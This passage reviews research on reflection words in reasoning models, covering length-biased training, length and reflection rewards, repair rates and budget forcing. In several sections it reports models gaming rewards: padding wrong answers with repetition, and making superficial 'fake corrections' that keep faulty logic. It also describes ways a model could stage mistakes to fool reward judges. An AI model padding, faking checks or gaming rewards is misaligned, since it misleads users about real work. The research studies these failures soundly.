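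In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web documents that were either rich in these habits or had few of them. Only the version trained on the documents rich in these habits went on to match Qwen. This comparison matters because knowledge of mathematics could also explain the result. Liu and colleagues found that extra mathematical pretraining alone raised the same Llama model's average score after reinforcement learning from 6.8% to 14.8% on five benchmarks. Knowledge probably matters a great deal on broad mathematics tests, whereas Countdown requires little beyond arithmetic and persistence, so it favours habits of search.

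A language model labelled the habits in Gandhi and colleagues' study, so those labels call for some caution. When Kou and colleagues had two language models label revisions in OLMo-3 traces, one model's labels showed revisions becoming rarer during reinforcement learning, while human annotators' labels for the same sentences showed them becoming more common. Gandhi and colleagues' main results are less vulnerable to labelling errors because they compare puzzle scores after different kinds of preparation.

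They also noticed a change in Qwen that counting reflection words would miss. Early on, it explicitly evaluated its attempts, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it continued the search without comment, trying one combination after another until one worked, as the separability view would predict.

### Larger models and other subjects

Every reinforcement learning run in Kou's study used a model with at most 32 billion parameters, rewarded final answers, and trained on mathematics in English. A larger base model might behave differently because it is better able to detect its own errors and has a wider range of rarely used phrases for training to draw on.

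In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model and report that self-verification emerged spontaneously. They attribute such behaviour to scale and reward, and say it needs no human demonstrations. But as Kou and colleagues point out, the report doesn't give the base model's rate of reflection markers. That omission matters more now than it did for earlier models, because recent base models often write reflection words before any reinforcement learning. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write "wait" between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens.

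## What happens when training rewards length or reflection words

In most of the reinforcement learning described so far, developers rewarded right answers and sometimes a correct format. Some training methods also favour long responses, by accident or by design, and a few reward reflection words directly. A model can often earn these extra rewards without checking its answer, so these methods are a good test of whether a model can learn to write more reflective text without re-examining its answers.

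### A bias towards long wrong answers

The method that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, which gives each attempt a score A_i relative to its group, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Liu and colleagues noticed that GRPO divides this score by the length of the attempt before using it to raise or lower the probability of each token:

push on each token in attempt *i* = A_i / (number of tokens in attempt *i*)

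GRPO divides each attempt's score by its length in tokens. If two wrong attempts both score −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.002 in a 500-token attempt but only 0.0005 in a 2,000-token one, so training discourages a "wait" in the long attempt a quarter as strongly as one in the short attempt. Among right answers, the tokens in shorter attempts get a larger boost. GRPO therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Adding text to a wrong answer reduces the penalty on each token, whatever the text contains.

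GRPO also divides each attempt's score by the spread of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores +3.87, but if half succeed, each success scores +1. Without the division, these scores would be 0.94 and 0.5. Training therefore strongly reinforces every word in a lucky success on a hard question.

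Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and compared the corrected method, Dr. GRPO, with the original on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under the original, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy. At least in this model, some of the growth in length was unrelated to better reasoning.

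Liu and colleagues found the same bias towards long wrong answers in all five open-source implementations they examined of an older method, proximal policy optimization, even though the method's formula doesn't contain it. One of the five is the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which almost never writes "wait", so the bias is evidently not enough to make a model use the word.

The bias probably doesn't explain most of the growth in R1-Zero's responses either. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on the same 500 questions. The average right answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. If the bias were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero correctly answered some harder questions that the base model got wrong, and harder questions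 tend to need longer answers.

### Rewarding length on purpose

Reasoning traces can also grow too long when developers reward only right answers. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on traces from a larger reasoning model, then trained them with a reward of 1 for each right answer. The two models' traces grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy collapsed.

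To control this growth, they designed a reward that depends on both correctness and length. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Among right answers, shorter ones earn more, which discourages waste. Among wrong answers, longer ones lose less, which is meant to encourage the model to think for longer when it is likely to fail. The reward follows half a cosine wave between two chosen values, r_0 for an answer of no length and r_max for one of the maximum length:

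reward = r_max + ½ (r_0 − r_max)(1 + cos(π × length / maximum length))

Suppose, using invented values, that a wrong answer receives a reward of −1 at zero tokens and 0 at the maximum of 16,000 tokens. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens then receives about −0.85, and one of 12,000 tokens about −0.15. The model can therefore avoid most of the penalty by making a wrong answer three times as long. A separate penalty applies if the answer reaches the limit.

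The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable, but with enough training the model learned to exploit it. On hard questions, it lengthened its traces by repeating itself instead of learning to solve the problems. Yeo and colleagues used the frequency of the word "alternatively" as a sign that the model was trying another approach, and it fell as repetition increased. The incentive to lengthen traces was strongest when accuracy was low, since only wrong answers were rewarded for extra length. A penalty on repeated phrases improved accuracy on the test problems and shortened the traces.

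In this case, a count of reflection words would have given some warning, because the padded traces contained fewer of them. But in another experiment, Yeo and colleagues shortened how far back through a trace the credit for a right answer reaches, so that tokens long before the answer received very little. The model then wrote "Alternatively," more often, as it quickly abandoned any approach that did not lead straight to an answer, and its performance got worse. More frequent reflection words can therefore be a sign that a model is giving up on approaches too soon.

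Trace length also depends on how right and wrong answers are rewarded. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for right answers rise with length, traces grew explosively. Traces also became longer when they lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones. They interpret the second result as learned risk aversion, because the model has to be more confident in an answer before it gains by stopping. The model may therefore write a long trace because it needs more certainty, but the incentive is the same whether it uses the extra tokens for checking or for filler.

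### Training without the right answers

If format and length were enough to improve a model, a rise in accuracy during training would say little about whether the model had learned to check its work. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested this by leaving the right answers out of the reward altogether. A response earned 1 point for presenting a well-formed mathematical answer, whatever its value, plus a length reward that peaked at half the maximum length:

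length reward = 1 − (1 − 2x)² if x is at most 0.5, and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² if x is greater

Here *x* is the response's length as a share of the maximum. A well-formed response earns 2 points in total at half the maximum length, 1.75 at a quarter, and 0 at the full length. So a wrong answer at half the maximum length earns more than a right answer at a quarter.

Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, and its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 36.6% to 56.8%. The same model reached 53.0% when trained on right answers and 51.6% when rewarded for format alone.

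Training on format and length has only a small lead over training on right answers. More than half of that lead comes from a test with only 30 problems, where the model trained on format and length solved ten and the other solved eight. Across six models, training on format and length did better in three and worse in three. It always reached at least 92% of the accuracy that training on right answers gave, even though its reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

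The likely explanation is that these models could already solve many of the problems but often failed to deliver an answer properly. Xin and colleagues found that about 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps, while the model was learning the format. When they sampled 64 responses per question, the untrained Qwen model answered 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems correctly at least once, and the trained model 94.4%. The prompt template also lowered the untrained model's score. Training raised its MATH-500 score from 50.8% to 76.8%, but the gain is much smaller when measured from the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues found without a template.

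Reflective words became more common when training rewarded length, especially on hard problems. When training rewarded right answers, they increased at first and then levelled off. Rewarding length can therefore produce more reflective text even when the model has no incentive to be right. However, the list of reflective words was broad and included "but", "since" and "step", which any longer solution is likely to contain.

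A model could earn the full reward by padding a guess to the right length, and Xin and colleagues saw something like this. In some responses, the model kept switching between approaches without solving the problem, at times repeating phrases in a way that may have exploited the length reward. Accuracy still improved overall despite this padding.

Reducing the reward beyond half the maximum length seems essential. When Xin and colleagues instead rewarded right answers and added a bonus that rose steadily with length, responses grew so quickly that by step 54, 52.9% of them were cut off. Accuracy fell sharply, even though a right answer still earned a full extra point.

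### Rewarding the words themselves

Developers who want cheaper models usually reward short responses, which can remove reflection words. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. They rewarded correct answers and gave extra reward to the shorter attempts at each problem. On grade-school word problems, responses shrank to 31% of their former length, the average distance between reflection words grew from 105 to 814 tokens, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. On the hardest competition problems, the distance grew only from 85 to 99 tokens and accuracy didn't fall.

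To counter this, they added a reward for the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". They counted words that appeared close together as one, so that "Wait, wait" would earn no more than a single "Wait". The reward depends on density, *D*, which is the number of these words divided by the number of tokens:

reflection reward = min(0, D / D_0.2 − 1)

D_0.2 is the density of reflection words below which a fifth of responses in the training data fall, about one word per 225 tokens. A 900-token response with no reflection words gets −1, one with two gets −0.5, and one with four or more gets 0. Because the reward is capped at zero, it only penalises responses with unusually few reflection words. Without the cap, the model could keep increasing its reward by adding more of them, which would promote overthinking.

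Deng and colleagues tried three thresholds alongside the original reward for short responses. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with up to 16,000 tokens per response.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Length compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 80.4% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 81.2% | 102% |
| Right answers and shortness | 76.9% | 57% |
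| The same, plus reflection words, lowest tenth penalised | 80.8% | 80% |
| The same, plus reflection words, lowest fifth penalised | 81.6% | 84% |
| The same, plus reflection words, lowest two-fifths penalised | 81.0% | 97% |

With an improved length reward that gave nothing to wrong answers, adding the reflection reward raised accuracy from 77.4% to 82.1%, while average length rose from 51% to 72% of the original.

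These results show that the reward protects accuracy, but not necessarily by preserving checks. A model that has to keep its reflection words also keeps more of its text, and the extra text could account for much of the gain. All the runs that kept at least 80% of the original length ended within about a point of one another in accuracy, including the run with no reward for reflection words or shortness.

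Results from another method in the same study support the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues trained a second model to find where a trace first reached an answer, cut the trace there, and used both the full and shortened versions in training. Combined with the original length reward, this method gave 79.5% accuracy at 52% of the original length, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy without rewarding any words. Reflection words still partly returned, and the distance between them on grade-school problems fell from 814 to 195 tokens.

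The simplest way for a model to earn the reflection reward without checking its work would be to write "but" every couple of hundred tokens. The trained model used reflection words about once every 110 tokens on average, slightly less often than before training. The reward was capped, and words beyond the cap earned nothing extra. Frequency alone does not establish whether a check follows each word.

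When Deng and colleagues removed everything after the trained model's first answer, its responses became 19% shorter and its accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 81.5%. They take the continued presence of this text as a sign that the model can still reflect, but it could equally be text that rarely changes the answer. Cutting the original model's traces at the first sentence that began with a reflection word reduced accuracy much more, from 80.4% to 38.7%, because the model was often still working out its answer at that point.

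### Rewarding only useful reflection

A more demanding reward would pay for a reflection word only when the step containing it helps. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, attempt this for creative writing, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong. They start from a reference text, an example of a good response, and calculate how probable the model considers that text after each step of its trace. A step counts as productive if it contains a word or phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and makes the reference text more probable. The reward is:

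reflection reward = tanh(number of productive steps / 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off as its input grows, so each additional productive step soon adds little to the reward. The reward is 0.46 for one step, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four. It makes up 70% of the total for writing tasks. The other 30% depends on how probable the reference text is after the whole response, compared with how probable it is after the model's other attempts at the same task. Jiang and colleagues also included mathematics problems in the training, for which they rewarded only right answers.

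A reward tied to usefulness is harder to exploit than one for density, but a model could still exploit the formula. Most steps that make progress on a task probably raise the chance of a good response, so a model could add "but" to ordinary planning and earn the reward without reconsidering anything. The formula also ignores falls in probability, so a model could write a misleading step, withdraw it with "wait" and earn a reward for the recovery. Jiang and colleagues count only whether the probability rises, not by how much, to stop models exploiting small fluctuations. But this means a trivial improvement earns the same reward as an important one.

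The researchers do not report a model using either trick, though their results give some reason for concern. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with both parts of the reward and with each part alone. Language models graded the writing, and higher scores are better.

| Training | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
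| Both parts of the reward | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Productive steps only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Whole response only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |

When trained with only the reward for productive steps, the model did worse on two of the four tests than it had before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may "optimize for the appearance of reasoning". The reward does seem to help when combined with the other part, mainly on the HelloBench generation test, where the score is about eight points higher than without it. But the reported standard deviation for that test is about ten points, so the gain is uncertain.

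Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, have a language model judge the reflection instead. They first fine-tune a model on its own critiques of solutions, keeping only critiques that reach the right answer. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores the reflection in each trace from 0 to 10. A reflection that marks a correct step as wrong, or a wrong step as correct, gets at most 2. Writing "Let me check" and then repeating the same faulty logic gets 3 to 5. Finding and fixing an error gets 6 to 8, and verifying the answer by a different method can get 9 or 10.

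This is the only reward in this group that directly targets performative deliberation, since an empty check should score badly if the judge recognises it. But the judge scores only the text, so it would give full marks to a well-written check that had no effect on the model's answer. A model that deliberately makes a mistake and then fixes it can also score higher than one that gets the step right and confirms it briefly. Wang and colleagues do not report any staged mistakes, but neither the judge's scores nor the model's accuracy would distinguish them from real ones.

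For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding only right answers or only reflection left accuracy on a 30-problem competition at around 42–44%. Rewarding both raised it to a peak of nearly 49%, but the finished model averaged 44.2% in the main evaluation, so the peak probably exaggerates the benefit. Across four benchmarks, the improvement over fine-tuning alone averaged 3.4 percentage points, both for this model and for one with 7 billion parameters.

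Wang and colleagues also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflection words that appear in responses with correct answers. This is weak evidence of better reflection. If a model wrote ten reflection words in every response, the ratio would equal its accuracy, so it would rise with accuracy even if none of the words led the model to check its work.

Their critique test is more informative. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model another model's solutions to the same 30 competition problems and asked it to critique and correct them. Seven of the solutions were already right. Before any of this training, the model corrected one wrong solution and made two right ones wrong. After fine-tuning on critiques, it corrected four and made one wrong, and after reinforcement learning, it corrected nine and made one wrong.

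Better mathematical ability alone does not explain the improvement. Before training, the model could already solve about 56% of these problems by itself, yet only 20% of the solutions were right after it had critiqued them. Training seems to have made it much more likely to reject a flawed solution. But the trained model solves about 63% of the problems by itself, so it may have corrected many of the solutions by solving the problem from scratch rather than by finding the error.

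## How often reflection corrects a wrong answer

A model that can fix another model's solutions may still rarely fix its own. *First Try Matters* counted how often models corrected their own answers in ordinary traces. It used 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The easiest set was MATH-500, and the hardest were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for high-school students. Each edition has 30 problems, and each model attempted every problem 32 times.

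A language model marked every line in each trace that stated an answer to the question, or a value one trivial step away from an answer. A separate program then judged whether each of these candidate answers was right. All the text between one candidate answer and the next counted as a reflection, whether or not it contained a reflection marker. Four people checked 426 of the candidates from 100 traces and accepted about 94%.

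As noted earlier, over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory. Mostly fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, yet it raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The paper's average token counts imply a somewhat lower range, about 15% to 41%.)

### A perfect checker would mostly confirm

A perfect checker would produce similar figures, so they are only weak evidence for the performance view. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 80 of 100 traces, and each trace contains five candidate answers and so four reflections. A perfect checker would confirm the 80 right answers at every reflection. It would correct the other 20 at the first reflection and confirm the corrected answers at the next three. Of the 400 reflections, 20 would be corrective and 380, or 95%, would be confirmatory. A model that never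 checked its answers would score 100%, so the share of confirmatory reflections barely distinguishes it from a perfect checker.

A low share of corrective reflections can mislead in the same way. In this example, if only 2% of the reflections were corrective, those 8 reflections could still correct 8 of the 20 wrong answers.

The share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs, *r* in the earlier formula, is more informative. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, reflection has repaired a net 2 of every 20 wrong answers, or one in ten:

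net repair share = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100% − first-answer accuracy)

*First Try Matters* doesn't report the net share of wrong answers that reflection corrects, but one can calculate it from the paper's accuracy figures. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it runs from about 7% for the weakest models to 19% for Qwen3-8B. The net share subtracts right answers that reflection spoils, so the true share corrected is at least as high. The net share differs greatly between easy and hard problems, as results for four of the models show.

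| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% (net repair 67%) | 72.7% → 80.3% (28%) | 81.7% → 82.1% (2%) | 67.9% → 70.8% (9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% (67%) | 78.4% → 82.6% (19%) | 89.6% → 90.0% (4%) | 85.8% → 86.2% (3%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% (33%) | 67.7% → 73.5% (18%) | 76.4% → 78.5% (9%) | 74.5% → 77.0% (10%) |
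| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% (38%) | 59.0% → 64.3% (13%) | 53.3% → 52.1% (−3%) | 33.8% → 35.4% (2%) |

Across all eight models, the net share is between 29% and 67% on MATH-500 but never exceeds 10% on the two AIME sets. This may be because mistakes on easy problems are often slips that a model can catch on a second look, while a model that fails an AIME problem may lack the idea it needs.

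Some of the MATH-500 repairs may be correct first answers that were misread as wrong, though. AIME answers are whole numbers, but many MATH-500 answers are expressions that a model can write in several ways. The human checkers found that about 6% of extracted candidates were not in the form the question required. Most of the models get fewer than 10% of their first answers on MATH-500 wrong, so even a few such misreadings would inflate the repair share considerably.

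The count also leaves out errors that a model corrects before giving its first candidate answer, as in the polar-coordinates trace. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B writes about 10,700 tokens before that point and 3,700 after it, so the count may leave out much of its checking.

The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B without the later reflections, using a small detector to stop it as soon as it stated an answer. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. When they let the model continue to a third candidate answer on questions that seemed likely to need a correction, the token savings fell to 24.5% and the accuracy loss fell to 2.9 points.

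### What models learn from reflective traces

The finding that training on reflection mainly improves first answers comes from a fine-tuning experiment in the same paper. The researchers took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer questions, from 6,754 with one candidate per trace down to 3,405 with six.

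A Llama model and a Qwen model were each fine-tuned on each set of traces. Training on traces with six candidate answers gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on traces with one, even though the six-candidate set covered half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, while the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. These training traces came from Qwen3-8B, and the split depends on the source. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which later corrections contributed 1.15.

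This design gave the models little chance to learn correction. Every trace in the six sets solved its problem, even when cut at the first candidate, so the added reflections must mostly have confirmed answers that were already right. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers found about 6,000 problems for which they had one trace with a correction and one with only confirmations, and varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate, the trained models' next candidate was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share of corrective traces increased.

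Reinforcement learning gave a similar result in the two models that the researchers could compare before and after it. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) is more optimistic about training on mistakes. On AIME 2024, a model trained to recover from errors wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, while a comparison model wrote them 60 and 29 times. The paper treats these counts as a sign that the model monitors its reasoning. But a model can write "I was wrong" about a right answer, or replace one wrong answer with another, so the net repair share would be much better evidence.

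### When later solutions make things worse

Continuing can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first full solution in a trace with the solutions that followed, excluding cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the later solutions turned a right answer wrong in 15.5% of the remaining cases and a wrong answer right in 5.4%. They therefore corrected about 6% of the wrong first solutions, close to the AIME figures above.

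The losses are harder to reconcile with *First Try Matters*, where the same model gained 2.9 points on the same problems. One study divides traces into whole solutions and the other divides them at each stated answer, and a model may not adopt the last solution it writes. Jiang and colleagues also left out the cases that stayed right, so their percentages don't measure what share of right first solutions a model later replaces with wrong ones.

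Their most direct evidence of performative deliberation comes from another test, in which they inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained an error and sorted its responses. During the first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections. During later solutions, 64.2% were what they call fake corrections, in which the model makes a superficial edit but keeps the same faulty logic. In another 31.1%, the model did not correct the error. Counting reflection words would not distinguish fake corrections from true ones.

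### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied a different event, a change of strategy partway through a trace. A program first searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I was wrong". If it found one, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the model had then materially revised its plan, for example by switching methods or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On a sample of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18, although any two annotators agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

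This strict definition helps explain why only 6.3% of traces contained a shift. The instructions to human annotators excluded small arithmetic fixes, so a recount like the one in the raspberry trace would probably not qualify.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was correct in 2.57% of traces with a shift in strategy and 16.44% of the rest. Most of that gap comes from combining results from three very different tasks. About 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles whether or not it changed strategy.

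In mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% for traces with a shift and 32.7% for those without. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. On cryptic crosswords, traces with a shift did better, at 20.1% against 9.6%, but this advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue. Models may change strategy mainly when an attempt is already going badly, so the remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing strategy lowers accuracy.

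The shift study also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. About 5% of its traces contained shifts, and those traces were again less accurate. But R1 solved only about half the problems, whereas its updated version solves 98.4% of them in *First Try Matters*. The shift study's mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, far below the usual length of R1's traces, so this test probably reveals little about how R1 normally reflects.

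### Reconsidering on request

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro expected that shifts might help when a model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many:

H = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token, and the researchers averaged *H* over the response. Spontaneous shifts did not reliably help even in the most uncertain fifth of traces. In mathematics, traces in that fifth with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than those without one, though the gap was not statistically significant.

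Asking models to reconsider worked better. The 8-point gain mentioned earlier, from asking each question again with a cue to reconsider, is the smallest model's average over all its mathematics traces, including those where it was confident. Two larger models had mixed results. Readers can calculate from the published counts how often the second attempt corrected a wrong answer and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

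| Model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% → 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% → 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% → 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as it was to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because two-thirds of its initial answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 66%. Only Qwen2.5-7B was clearly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one.

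The timing of a request to reconsider therefore matters. In a further test on 500 problems, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was correct. This held for three wordings of the request. All three asked the model to reconsider, so the test can't separate the effect of that request from the effect of a second attempt.

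### Reflection where it isn't needed

*First Try Matters* reports that most of the models tested reflect less on harder problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, states an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. If reflection helps most when a model is uncertain, models should reflect more on hard problems. The researchers conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

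That conclusion is based on the number of reflections. Measured in tokens, all eight models write less after their first answer on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. They do restate their answers more often on MATH-500, and for most of them reflection makes up a larger share of the trace. By the repair shares calculated above, reflection is also more useful on MATH-500. Much of it is still overthinking, since over 90% of the stronger models' first answers there are already right.

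Longer traces can also be less accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* finds that on several AIME problems, R1's accuracy rises with trace length, peaks and then falls. Length alone doesn't explain these errors. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), wrong traces contain more unproductive self-reflection than right traces of similar length.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, which doesn't change a right answer, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. They took reasoning traces from models that reason about images, cut each trace after every line, and made the model answer immediately. In 24% of traces on open-ended questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones, the model could give the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy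 by nearly 10 points on average, but no real system could do this without knowing the right answer in advance. This stopping rule also counts lucky guesses as correct, since a model that wavers between two options will be right at some point.

### A first guess that gets in the way

Overthinking may begin with a guess that never appears in the trace. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' first guesses by making them answer each question 64 times without reasoning. It then measured how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached by reasoning. In the main results, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where this difference was larger, and reflection words became more frequent as the difference grew. The models' reasoning took about as long to reach a first answer in both halves, which suggests that harder questions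 were not the main cause.

In one example, R1 correctly counts three r's in "strawberry", but its immediate guess is two. It keeps returning to the question after it has the right answer.

To test whether the guess causes the extra reflection, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the model reached a first answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. On AIME 2025, for example, the model solved 14 of the 30 problems instead of 11. Deleting the question removes a source of bias, but a model also needs the question to check whether it has answered it.

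Their other experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned a model on statements of wrong answers to questions it had previously guessed well, and the average length of its traces grew from 355.5 tokens to 454.9. When they taught it right answers to questions it had guessed badly, the average fell from 600.8 to 412.1. They trained the comparison models on statements about other questions, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference.

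Dang and colleagues describe the extra reflection as lacking meaningful self-evaluation. Their results also fit the view that "wait" marks a real conflict between the model's working and its immediate guess. But the guess is a poor standard for checking the working, since on AIME 2024 R1's immediate guesses were right on only 3.3% of the problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning. A model that rechecks a sound calculation because it conflicts with such a guess may therefore be genuinely re-examining its answer but wasting effort.

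### Trace length and difficulty

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes to test the common assumption that a long trace means a model found the problem hard. They could measure a maze's difficulty exactly by counting the operations that A\*, a standard search algorithm, needs to find the shortest path. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes from one generator, each with a record of every step A\* took and the resulting path.

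On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the maze's difficulty. This relation disappeared on mazes of a different style. On the easiest test, a grid with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that any link to difficulty comes from approximate recall.

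The experiment shows that a long trace does not always mean a hard problem, but it is only loosely related to a reasoning model writing "wait", because the maze model learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and never wrote a reflection word. Its long traces on empty grids look more like a failure to handle unfamiliar input than like overthinking.

Training can also directly target the relation between trace length and question difficulty. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and writes its shortest traces on easy questions and its longest on hard ones. But the paper counts a question as hard if both this model and a comparison model got it wrong, so the long traces may partly reflect reasoning that went wrong.

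## Forcing a model to go on with "Wait"

When a model sets the length of its own trace, the long traces tend to be the ones where something went wrong, so it is hard to tell what the extra text contributed. Budget forcing avoids this problem because a program controls when the trace ends. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it to improve accuracy by using more computation. Researchers can also use it as an experiment, by making a model that is about to stop continue from "Wait" and checking whether the answer improves.

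### The algorithm and its first result

One half of the technique cuts a trace short, and the other half keeps it going. Given a maximum length and a number of forced continuations, the program works as follows:

1. Let the model generate its trace one token at a time.
2. If the trace reaches the maximum length, append the marker that ends it, and optionally the words "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer with what it has.
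3. If the model produces the end marker itself and forced continuations remain, remove the marker, append "Wait" and return to step 1.
4. If the model produces the end marker and no continuations remain, let it answer.

Nothing in step 3 depends on whether the current answer is right, so a right answer gets the same "Wait" as a wrong one.

Muennighoff and colleagues applied this to s1, their fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems, with one attempt at each. The gains flattened out at six forced continuations, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

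The gains on two other tests came partly from the length limit, which makes a model that is stuck in a loop give its best guess. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The length limit alone raised these scores to 93.0% and 57.6%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, forcing the model to continue twice each time.

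| Text appended | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing (end marker blocked) | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm". Making it continue with nothing appended gave worse results, and it solved 14 fewer MATH-500 problems than when it was allowed to stop. Extra length alone therefore didn't help, which favours the functional view, but the choice among the three reflection words hardly mattered. The comparison lacks a neutral phrase such as "Next,", so it doesn't establish whether the words helped by prompting a check or just by giving the model a natural way to continue.

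### Separating the two halves

s1's accuracy rises steadily with trace length, much like the curves OpenAI had published for its o1 model. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) asked which half of budget forcing produces this curve. Wu first tested the cutting-off half alone on AIME 2024, with s1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models that had no training on long reasoning traces. All four produced a rising curve, including the Qwen model s1 was made from.

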